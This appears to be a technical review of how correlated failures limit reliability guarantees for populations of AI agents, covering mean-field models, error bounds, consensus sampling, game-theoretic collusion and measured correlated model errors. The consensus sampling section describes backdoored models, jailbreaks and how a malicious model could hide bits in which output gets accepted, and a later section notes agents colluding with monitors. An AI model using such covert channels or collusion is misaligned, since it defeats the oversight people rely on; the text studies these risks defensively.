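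**At exactly 1**, the average opinion no longer follows a bell curve. *Applications of Stein's method for concentration inequalities* (2009) notes that the average's typical size is of order n^(−1/4), instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the random variation therefore takes sixteen times as many agents, compared with four times as many below 1.

**Above 1.** A large population settles where the average opinion reproduces itself, which means that m must solve

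m = tanh(βm).

For β = 1.2 the solutions are 0 and about ±0.66. The even split is unstable, because any small majority grows, so the population ends up divided about 83 to 17. Without a lean, either side is equally likely to win. The expected value of m is still zero, but in a large population m is almost never near zero. Once the winning side is known, the outcome is easy to predict, because the majority's share typically varies by only 0.7 percentage points in a population of 10,000.

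The correlation between two agents at β = 1.2 is m², or about 0.43, however large the population is. By the formula in the previous section, the effective number of agents can't exceed 2.3. The winning side acts as a shared factor, even though the agents had no built-in common bias and each had its own source of randomness.

Chatterjee proves that, whatever the value of β, m is very likely to come close to solving the equation above when the population is large. This rules out most values of m, but it doesn't determine which solution the population will reach.

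### How influence magnifies a slight lean

Real agents rarely find two options exactly equal. A shared lean h changes the probability of choosing +1 to ½[1 + tanh(βm + h)], and a large population settles where

m = tanh(βm + h).

With a lean of h = 0.02, an agent that sees an even split chooses +1 with probability 51%. At β = 0.9 the solution is m = 0.18, so the population divides about 59 to 41. The split is wider because the lean makes a few more agents choose +1, which raises m and leads a few more to do the same. For very small leans, this feedback multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − β), the same factor by which influence increases the variance.

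The table shows both effects for 10,000 agents. The middle column gives the share that chooses +1 when there is no lean, with its typical random variation. The last column gives the share that chooses +1 once a population with the 51% lean has settled.

| Majority force β | No lean | Individual preference of 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, ± 0.5 points | 51.0% |
| 0.5 | 50%, ± 0.7 points | 52.0% |
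| 0.9 | 50%, ± 1.6 points | 59.0% |
| 1 | 50%, ± 5.4 points | 69.0% |
| 1.2 | 83% or 17%, ± 0.7 points | 84.5% |

Influence between agents adds random variation to the group's choice, but it can strengthen the group's lean toward the preferred option even more. In the earlier example of 1,001 independent agents with a 51% preference, the preferred option won 74% of the time. With influence at β = 0.9, it would win about 97% of the time. Influence can therefore make a population more predictable, and also more often wrong when the shared bias favours the wrong option.

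Above β = 1, an even slighter lean can decide the outcome. *When does the chaos in the Curie-Weiss model stop to propagate?* (Jalowy, Kabluchko and colleagues, 2023) states that, in the limit of a large population, two outcomes are possible if there is no lean, but only the favoured one remains if there is any lean, however small. With β = 1.2 and an individual preference of 50.05%, the long-run odds that the majority is on the favoured side are roughly exp(2hmn) to 1, which is nearly 4 to 1 for 1,000 agents and about 500,000 to 1 for 10,000.

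However, reaching the long-run outcome can take a very long time. For small leans, the equation still has a solution near m = −0.66, and a large population that starts there may stay there far longer than anyone will observe it. If the agents instead start with random opinions, early chance events and the lean both affect the outcome. A simple approximation for the first stage gives the favoured side about a 58% chance of winning among 10,000 agents and a 98% chance among a million. The outcome therefore depends on the population's history as well as its size.

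Language models can produce the same combination of close agreement and bias. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), simulated agents exchanged views that began with an average of 0.50. When no agent was stubborn, the spread of opinions shrank about a thousandfold with each of the four models tested. The agents converged on 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with its smaller version, but on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Each model tended to misread other agents' views in a particular direction, and these errors built up as agents adopted what they had heard. Measuring only how closely the agents agreed would not have revealed the bias.

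### Very large populations

The equation for m is a mean-field limit, a description of a very large population in which each agent responds only to the population's overall state, here a single number, rather than to thousands of separate influences.

Agents in such a population become nearly independent of each other, because each has only a tiny effect on the overall state. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. Under the definition in *Abstract Formulation of Mean-Field Models and Propagation of Chaos* (2025), the statistical dependence among any fixed number of agents vanishes as the population grows.

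The definition concerns small groups, and a guarantee about the total needs more than that. Jalowy and colleagues calculate how large a group can be before the dependence reappears. In the Curie–Weiss model it stays negligible as long as the group is a vanishing share of the population, but not if the group is a fixed share. With no lean and β below 1, the number of +1 opinions in a fraction α of the population has

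1 + αβ/(1 − β)

times the variance it would have under independence. At β = 0.9, a sample of 100 agents out of 10,000 has only 9% more variance than 100 independent agents. An auditor would probably conclude that the agents were independent, although the variance of the whole population is ten times what independence implies.

In a population of N agents, the mean-field prediction typically has an error of order 1/√N. *Mean-field branching SDEs* (2026) derives an error of this size by pairing each agent with an imaginary twin that responds to the mean-field average instead of the agents' actual average. The twins are independent, so their average has the usual sampling error of order 1/√N. The proof then has to show that the real agents stay close to their twins.

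Whether one average can describe a population depends on what its agents observe. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) fitted simple formulas to a language model's decisions about work and spending in a simulated economy, then used them to simulate large populations with little computation. When all agents respond to the same population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate, the average's error falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When each community sees its own version of the figure, adding agents to existing communities eventually stops reducing the error, and only adding communities reduces it further.

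Even private misperceptions can leave an error that adding more agents doesn't remove. If each agent sees a slightly different figure and the response to it is curved, the average response differs from the response to the average figure. In Itkin's model, spending responded almost in a straight line, so the error would keep falling until the population reached about 25,000. The decision to work levelled off at one end of its range, so its error stopped falling at about 29 agents and was still 0.018 in simulations with 100 to 3,200 agents. The simulated agents were fitted formulas, so the simulations are a better test of the mathematics of large groups than of how thousands of language models would behave together.

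Small errors can also accumulate over time. Itkin uses a standard argument in which each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. If L is below 1, the total error never exceeds ε/(1 − L). If L equals 1, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if L is above 1, it grows exponentially. A mean-field forecast may therefore be accurate over an hour but useless over a month.

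### Common noise

The mean-field limits described so far are predictable because each agent has its own source of randomness. Common noise is a shared factor that varies over time and disturbs every agent, such as a stream of news or the changing reliability of a tool they all use.

Melchor Hernandez (2026), in *Backward-Forward Interacting Systems with Probability-Valued Strategies and Common Noise*, studies agents that adapt their strategies while one random process affects them all. In the limit of a very large population, the agents are independent only once the path of that process is fixed. The path determines the population's overall state, so the state is random too. For a limited number of agent types and a short enough period, the expected squared distance between a population of N agents and this limit is of order 1/N. The limit therefore predicts the response to a given path more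 accurately when there are more agents, but it doesn't predict which path will occur.

Common noise can have a much larger effect when the agents also influence each other. Suppose the lean in the Curie–Weiss model is +0.02 on half of all days and −0.02 on the others, perhaps because of the tone of the morning's news. Without influence, a very large population divides 51 to 49 one way or the other. At β = 0.9 it divides 59 to 41, so its distance from an even split grows from 1 percentage point to 9. The correlation between two agents rises from 0.0004 to about 0.03. Influence therefore lowers the limit on the effective number of agents from 2,500 to about 31.

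A population can also generate common noise internally. Bally and Löcherbach (2026), in *Emergence of Common Noise*, consider systems in which every member is exposed to the sum of many small random inputs, as in a network of neurons. Suppose each of N agents sends a random signal to everyone. If the signals are of order 1/N, their sum vanishes in a large population. If they are of order 1/√N, each signal still becomes negligible, but their sum approaches a random process that affects all the agents at once. The agents are then independent only conditional on that process. Removing every external source of shared disturbance therefore does not always make the total predictable.

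### A worked bound for a pipeline of agents

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, apply mean-field reasoning to teams that pass work from one role to another, as when one agent writes code that another tests. Each piece of work is either sound or corrupted. An agent introduces a new error with probability g. If its input was already corrupted, a check catches the problem with probability c, and otherwise the corruption passes on. If every role has the same rates and a fraction m(t) of the work is corrupted at step t, the mean-field prediction for the next step is

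m(t + 1) = g + (1 − g)(1 − c)m(t).

The corrupted share of the work settles at g/(g + c − gc), where g is the rate of new errors and c is the share of inherited errors that checks catch. If g is 10% and c is 60%, 15.6% of the work ends up corrupted. Without checks, 93% is corrupted after 25 steps, and eventually all of it is. Perfect checks would still leave 10% corrupted, because checks in this model catch only inherited errors, not new ones.

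The number u = (1 − g)(1 − c) is the fraction of existing corruption that survives a step, and it plays the same part as total influence did earlier. If roles have different rates, u is the largest value for any role. With at least N agents in each role, random sampling adds an expected error of at most 1/(2√N) per step, and the error from earlier steps shrinks by a factor of u. Adding up the series gives

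expected deviation from the prediction ≤ 1/[2(1 − u)√N].

With the rates above, u is 0.36, and the expected deviation stays below 0.8 percentage points when there are 10,000 agents per role. If u were 0.96, the bound would be 12.5 points. Because the bound applies to the average deviation, it gives only a weak guarantee about rare events. When u is 0.36, it guarantees that the chance of a deviation of 8 points or more is at most about 10%.

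Anand and Singh simulated three-role teams with 250 to 64,000 agents per role. The error fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N, and the average error never exceeded the bound. At u = 0.96, the average error fell from 0.083 in the smallest teams to 0.005 in the largest, about a tenth of the long-run bound. The simulations followed the same rules as the theorem and contained no language models, so they confirm the algebra but don't show that the model is realistic.

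The bound assumes that, given the current state of the team, agents make and miss errors independently of each other and independently draw their inputs from the previous role's work. Anand and Singh warn that errors from a shared model can break the first assumption, and that their results don't automatically extend to correlated failures.

Another simulation used 2,000 clusters of eight agents, in which a shared shock sometimes made a whole cluster fail at once. The agents' individual error rate was lowered so that each agent still made new errors 10% of the time. With a 5% chance of a shock at each step, the correlation between failures within a cluster rose from about zero to 0.47. The average share of corrupted work barely changed, from 16.8% to 16.7%, so someone who monitored only that average would not have noticed that the agents were no longer independent.

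The total stayed stable in this test because the 2,000 clusters had separate shocks. If one shock hit all 16,000 agents instead, all the work would be corrupted in one step in twenty. The expected deviation from the prediction would then be at least 4 percentage points at any population size, whereas the formula for independent agents gives a limit of 0.7 points.

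## Theory: guarantees that do not assume independence

The pipeline bound assumes that agents err independently, so it fails when one shock hits every agent. Several older bounds hold however the agents' failures are related. They use only each agent's own failure rate, which single-agent tests can measure.

The simplest guarantee is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Suppose five AI checkers review every payment and each misses 2% of the fraudulent ones. The chance that at least one checker misses a given fraudulent payment is then at most 10%. If the checkers were independent, it would be 9.6%, only slightly below the bound. The bound also works well for rare events in large populations. If each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a customer's database today, the chance that any of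 them does so is at most one in a thousand. It is difficult to show that each agent's rate is that low.

A fraud gets through only if all five checkers miss it, and here dependence matters far more. The Fréchet bounds give the possible range for the probability of this happening. The upper limit is 2%, because the five can't all miss a fraud more often than any one of them does, and they reach it if they always miss the same frauds. The lower limit is 0%, because their misses might never all coincide. If the checkers missed frauds independently, the probability would be 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, roughly six million times smaller than the upper limit. Testing each checker separately can't show where in this range the true probability lies.

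For a system that needs every agent to succeed, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, write out the corresponding range. If m agents succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then

max(0, Σpᵢ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ.

The lower limit on the probability that all m agents succeed comes from applying the union bound to their failures. It is zero whenever the agents' average reliability is 1 − 1/m or less, so four agents that each succeed 75% of the time could have no chance of all succeeding together. If they were independent, that chance would be 32%.

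By Markov's inequality, the number of failures X satisfies P(X ≥ k) ≤ E[X]/k, because a count that reached k more often would have a higher average. For the earlier population of 1,000 agents that each fail 5% of the time, the chance of 100 or more failures is at most 50/100, or 50%, compared with the 0.7% that Hoeffding's inequality gave under independence. The 50% can actually occur. If exactly 100 agents, chosen at random each time, fail on half of all days and none fail on the others, each agent still fails 5% of the time.

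The same reasoning limits the accuracy of a majority vote. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time make 0.6 errors per case on average. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, so it is wrong at most 30% of the time. It reaches 30% if errors always come in pairs, and it is always right if errors never coincide. The vote's accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%, whereas independent errors would give 89.6%. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, found the same limits by listing every way in which three such classifiers could be right or wrong on 20 or 30 items.

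Adding voters weakens this guarantee. The minimum accuracy falls from 80% with a single voter to 70% with three and 67% with five, and it approaches 60% as the group grows.

### How partial knowledge narrows the range

Testing agents on the same cases supplies some of the missing information. Suppose tests show that each pair of the five checkers misses the same fraud 0.1% of the time. Then all five can miss it at most 0.1% of the time. This is a twentieth of the earlier limit but still about 300,000 times the rate for independent checkers.

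For three voters, let q be the probability that a given pair is wrong together and t the probability that all three are wrong. Adding up q for the three pairs counts each case with exactly two errors once and each case with three errors three times. Hence

P(majority is wrong) = 3q − 2t.

Tests of pairs measure q but not t, which can lie anywhere from 0 to q in the examples below.

| Known about three voters with 80% accuracy | Majority is right |
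|---|---|
| Nothing more | 70% to 100% |
| Each pair is wrong together 6% of the time (ρ = 0.125) | 82% to 94% |
| Each pair is wrong together 4% of the time (ρ = 0) | 88% to 96% |
| The three are fully independent | 89.6% |

Even when every pair of voters is uncorrelated, the possible answers span eight percentage points, because the three voters could still be dependent in a way that does not show up in any pair. Measuring t as well would give the exact answer.

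Dependence can also raise a majority's accuracy. Kuncheva and colleagues listed the 28 possible patterns of success and failure for three classifiers that are each right on 6 of 10 items. Depending on the pattern, the majority was right on 4 to 9 items, and in 12 patterns it beat the 64.8% accuracy expected under independence. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues later derived general limits on majority accuracy from the dependence between pairs of classifiers (*Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, 2003). The greatest improvement over a single classifier requires every pair to have the same negative dependence.

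The probability that a unanimous answer is correct also has a range. *Collaborative Redundant Agents*, by Zavala, Huhns and García-Vega, gives the example of three weather agents that are each right 70% of the time and all forecast rain. The probability that they are right can be anywhere from 70%, if they run the same program, to 100%, if they never fail together.

### Certifying a system from joint tests

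Bhardwaj and colleagues turn this idea into a certificate for a team of agents. They give each agent a contract, a list of rules that code can check, and say the agent succeeds at a task if it breaks none of the strict rules. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that every agent in the team succeeds.

The method starts from a record of which agents succeeded on each of a set of shared tasks. For each agent, each pair and, if the data allow, each group of three, it calculates how often all the members succeeded, with a margin of error because the number of tests is limited. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, searches every way of assigning probabilities to those patterns that fits the measured rates within their margins. The certified floor is the lowest probability of all four succeeding that it finds.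 If the true rates lie within the margins, the true probabilities are among the candidates, so the floor can't be higher than the true probability that all four succeed.

Their main experiment shows why they avoid multiplying reliabilities. Two agents worked in sequence on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, 6,000 in each of three conditions. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model in one condition, a smaller model from the same company in another, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the third.

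Two agents running copies of the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed, both did in 90.0% of cases. This matters most when the second agent is a backup. For a team that needs both agents to succeed, assuming independence underestimates reliability. Multiplying their success rates gives 38%, but both succeeded on 60% of tasks. Positive dependence therefore makes a chain of agents more reliable, and a set of backups less reliable, than independence would imply.

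Part of the overlap could have come from the second agent receiving the first one's faulty work. But in a separate layout where agents never saw each other's output, two copies still failed together in about 83% of the cases where at least one failed.

Using a different model for the second agent reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. When both agents used the same model, the odds that the second failed were about 780 times as high if the first had failed as if it had succeeded. This ratio fell to about 130 when the second agent used a smaller model from the same company, and to about 110 when it used Gemma. The difference between those two ratios could be due to chance, so the experiment is no evidence that changing company helps once the model is different. The experiment included only one substitute of each kind, and the smaller model also failed more often, so it is hard to separate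 the effect of using a different model from that of using a weaker one.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the certificate on four copies of one model and 717 tasks. All four copies succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. The certified floor was 24.6% when calculated from single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were added. The agents' average success rate was probably low enough to make the Fréchet floor zero, since copies of this model succeeded about 61% of the time in a similar test.

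The certificate is useful mainly when nobody has run the complete team. In this test all four agents had worked on the same tasks, so counting the tasks on which all four succeeded would have given a higher floor, about 50%. The certificate still assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one unchanging mix. Allowing for somewhat more dependence between tasks than the data showed lowered the floors by at most 2.7 percentage points. A new model version, a different mix of tasks or a rearranged team requires a new certificate. The number of patterns doubles with each added agent, so the method can't handle a team of fifty without splitting it up.

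Bhardwaj and colleagues show that a floor calculated by fitting a bell-shaped shared factor, like the one in the Vasicek model, can become less reliable with more data. They constructed a group of three agents that each succeed 60% of the time, with each pair succeeding together 46.5% of the time. Under the bell-curve model, all three would succeed together 39.2% of the time, but in the constructed group they do so only 33.0% of the time. No test of single agents or pairs could reveal the difference. In simulations, this floor should have been valid 95% of the time, but it was valid 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data shrank the safety margin around the wrong number. The certificate that assumes no particular shape was valid in every simulation.

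### Consensus sampling

Voting and joint testing both require someone to recognise a failure or match one answer with another. Neither task is easy with long programs or images, because they may contain hidden flaws and two models will almost never produce identical ones. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same output.

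The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also chooses R, the maximum number of attempts. Each attempt has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models had of producing exactly y.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

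If no output passes within R attempts, the system abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

The division in step 3 makes the method safe. The chance of producing y in step 1 is the average of all k models' probabilities of producing it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the safe models. Suppose two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of writing a program with a certain backdoor, and a third, malicious model writes it half the time. Step 1 will often produce the malicious model's program, but the method accepts it so rarely that the chance of releasing it is one in a million per attempt, and at most one in 100,000 over ten attempts.

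In general, for any set of unsafe outputs,

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

Nobody has to define the unsafe set or recognise its members, and the models' errors may be related in any way. But the safe models must be very safe. In a 2025 talk, also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai says that today's models might have a 5% chance of being jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safety training). With ten attempts, the limit on risk would be 50%, which is too high to be useful. A shared bias towards unsafe outputs would therefore defeat the method by raising every model's risk at once. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in a few models than against jailbreaks, since some jailbreaks work on many models.

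The probability of abstaining is (1 − Z)ᴿ, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. To calculate their overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to each output and add these up over all outputs. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that share no outputs. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the system abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 attempts and at most 0.5% of the time with 50, but going from 10 to 50 attempts also raises the limit on risk fivefold.

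The abstention limit requires a majority of safe models. If half or more were malicious, they could assign zero probability to everything the safe models write. The s smallest numbers would then all be zero for those outputs, and the malicious models could force the system to abstain every time, though the limit on risk would still hold.

The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between models. Two good models may phrase the same answer differently, and over a long text these differences can make the overlap extremely small. Overlap is much larger for short answers, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. Models from different developers are less likely to share a flaw but also tend to overlap less, while copies of one model overlap completely but share every flaw. Kalai and colleagues suggest steering varied models towards a common style of output, for instance by having large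 models give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer.

One experiment tested consensus sampling on images that could contain a hidden message. Two sources were ordinary runs of the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third used the same model to hide a fictitious card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling released none, and the abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. This was an easy case, because the two safe sources were the same model and the third always produced one fixed image that the others had practically no chance of producing. With only 30 prompts, the data are compatible with a release rate of up to 12%.

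The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so it weakens for agents that take many steps. By the union bound, the limit on risk for 1,000 outputs is 1,000 times the limit for one. A malicious model can also pass on hidden information by influencing which output gets accepted. With R attempts, it can pass on up to log₂(R + 1) bits each time. That is about 3.5 bits for ten attempts, enough to send a long message over thousands of outputs.

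*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When every attempt fails, with probability 1/2 it returns one of the rejected outputs, preferring those that came closest to acceptance. Such an output has not passed step 3, so the original proof of safety doesn't cover it.

### Guarantees for self-interested agents

The guarantees so far concern errors. Agents that each pursue their own goal can also produce a bad collective outcome without making any errors, as when every driver takes the fastest road and the road jams. Game theorists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The equilibrium is usually a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

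When many agents choose routes through a network and the delay on each link rises linearly with the number of agents using it, the price of anarchy is at most 5/2. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias gave one of the two original proofs in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*.

An example with three agents and six servers shows that the limit can't be lowered. The delay at each server equals its number of users. Agent 1 needs either servers A1 and B1 or servers A2, B2 and B3. Agent 2 needs either A2 and B2 or A3, B3 and B1, and agent 3 needs either A3 and B3 or A1, B1 and B2. If all three take their first option, each has a delay of 2, for a total of 6. If all three take their second, each A server has one user and each B server has two, so each agent has a delay of 5, for a total of 15. Yet no agent gains by switching back alone, because it would join one user at an A server and two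 at a B server, and its delay would still be 2 + 3 = 5.

Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, found a common structure in many such proofs, which he calls a smoothness argument. Let s be any outcome and s* the best one, let C be the total cost, and let Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) be agent i's cost if it alone switches to its choice in s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for all outcomes,

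Σ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

In an equilibrium no agent gains by switching alone, so C(s) is at most the sum on the left. Therefore C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and if μ is below 1, rearranging gives

C(s) ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] C(s*).

One example of a straight-line delay is a delay equal to the link's number of users. Let a link with this delay have z users now and y in the best outcome. An agent that switches to the link finds at most z + 1 users there, including itself, so the y agents that would use it in the best outcome contribute at most y(z + 1) to the sum. For whole numbers y and z, this is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z², where y² is the link's total delay in the best outcome and z² is its total delay now. The same inequality works for any straight-line delay. Adding up all links gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives the limit of 5/2.

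This limits the total delay but not the delay each agent suffers. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that when agents have different starting points and destinations, the longest delay any agent suffers can exceed the best achievable maximum by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of agents. If some agents send more traffic than others, the limit on the total rises to about 2.62 times the best achievable total.

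### Why the limit covers correlated choices

The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome, equilibrium or not, so it also holds on average over any mixture of outcomes, however correlated the agents' choices are. The proof's only assumption about behaviour is that no agent would do better on average by always making its choice from s*.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint outcomes that meets this condition for every fixed choice. As *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) defines it, for every agent i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

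E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)].

The agents may all follow the same traffic report or share the same random numbers. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) had already extended some of the results for straight-line delays to a narrower kind of correlated equilibrium. Roughgarden's theorem extends every limit proved by a smoothness argument to the broader kind, without weakening the limit.

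Agents can reach such an equilibrium by learning. An agent has no regret if its average cost over many rounds is no higher than if it had repeated the best single choice every round, given what the others did. Simple learning rules achieve this in the long run. If all the agents have no regret, their average total cost is at most 5/2 times the best possible. A little remaining regret raises this limit only slightly, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018).

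Shared biases can still cause large losses if the agents haven't learned to avoid them. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model each send a job to one of ten identical servers, and each job's delay equals the number of jobs on its server. If the jobs are spread evenly, each has a delay of 100. If all the copies pick the same server, each job has a delay of 1,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because every agent has high regret, since it could have used an empty server with a delay of 1. Regret would still be high if the copies moved together to a new server each round, because an agent that stayed at one server would share it with the others only one round in ten, for an average delay of about 101.

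The guarantee therefore replaces independence with an assumption about learning. An operator can check this assumption if the cost of each alternative can be worked out from the logs, as it can here from server loads. In many other tasks, nobody knows what the alternatives would have led to. The guarantee also applies to averages, so the only general way to bound single rounds is Markov's inequality, which implies that the total cost can exceed 25 times the best possible in at most a tenth of rounds.

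### Where these guarantees stop

Basic smoothness arguments assume known payoffs. In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, Roughgarden (2014) shows that the limits still hold when agents have private goals, provided that the game meets a slightly stronger smoothness condition and the agents' preferences are drawn independently. No general theorem of this kind exists for correlated preferences. In one of his examples, many goods are sold at once in separate auctions, and each winner pays the second-highest bid. If preferences are independent, and values and bids meet some restrictions, an equilibrium achieves at least half of the greatest possible value. When preferences are correlated, the guaranteed share shrinks as the number of goods grows. The general guarantee therefore still requires independent preferences, and agents built on the same model might well violate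 that assumption.

Agents' goals can also differ in kind. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) studies players who care partly about others' costs, and its bounds rely on a modified smoothness condition. An agent with an unanticipated goal may not satisfy the conditions of any proven bound.

Coalitions are a further gap, because the equilibrium condition considers only one agent changing its choice at a time. Members of a group might accept worse outcomes than they could get by leaving, for example when they flood a server to drive rivals away. Each member then has regret as an individual, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. AI agents may be unusually good at forming such groups. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that agents could make credible commitments by showing each other their code or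 reasoning. Its open problems include how to prevent collusion between agents and the systems that monitor them, which kind of equilibrium to use for agents that can commit, and what "independent" should mean when a safety method relies on independent models.

Strategies that depend on history cause a subtler problem. Suppose two pricing agents keep prices high and each answers any cut with a long price war. Each agent appears to have regret, because a lower price would have earned more against the rival's recorded prices. But that calculation ignores how a cut would have changed the rival's later prices. Keeping its price high may be in each agent's interest, and if so, the agent has no reason to become the kind of learner that the theorem requires.

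## Measurement: do different models make the same mistakes?

To get guarantees from the bounds above, we first have to measure error rates and correlations. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program, every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. The system can be far more reliable than the individual versions, provided they fail independently.

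### The software precedent

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that condition. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They did not discuss the task with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

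Individually, the versions were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared education at one university can't explain them. For example, some students forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

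Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that these critics described it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and that calculations that assume independence can therefore overstate reliability. They did not conclude that voting is useless.

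*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that programs' failures can be correlated even if their programmers have nothing in common except the task. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on input x. The input is the shared factor from the earlier model, so the covariance between the failures of two randomly chosen versions is the variance of θ(x). Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard. This result is an average over many pairs of programmers, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs.

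Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest cause 10% of programmers' versions to fail. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five versions would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17 versions to do as well.

AI coding agents have made such experiments easy to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit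 inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often made no difference. There were 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. However, one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting removed that program's errors but couldn't remove a mistake shared by two members of a group, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

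### Two models, one wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of language models' errors. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford benchmark collection. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

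For the multiple-choice questions, the measure was how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choice would give 33% agreement, and the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually have nine wrong options, random choice would give 13%, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time. Agreement above the random rate is to be expected, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to both people and models.

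Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 on Helm, after allowing for other measured differences. In the same regressions, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on their errors more often, by about 5 points on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 on Helm, even if they came from different companies.

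One possible explanation is that strong models have converged on similar reasoning. Another is that the few questions they still miss are unusual, perhaps because they contain an especially tempting wrong option or because the answer key is wrong. The data don't separate these explanations. A rising correlation also doesn't always mean more joint errors. If two models each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of questions. If two stronger models each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 6.4%.

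Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity. According to Kim and colleagues, it adjusts for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability a model gives to each option as well as its final choice. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

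Kim and colleagues show how shared errors distort a judge's marks when the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions, and a weaker model is right on 70%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 20%. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, the judge marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct. The weaker model scores 82%, while a perfect model would score only 80%. In the Helm data, judges likewise inflated the scores of models weaker than themselves and marked down stronger ones.

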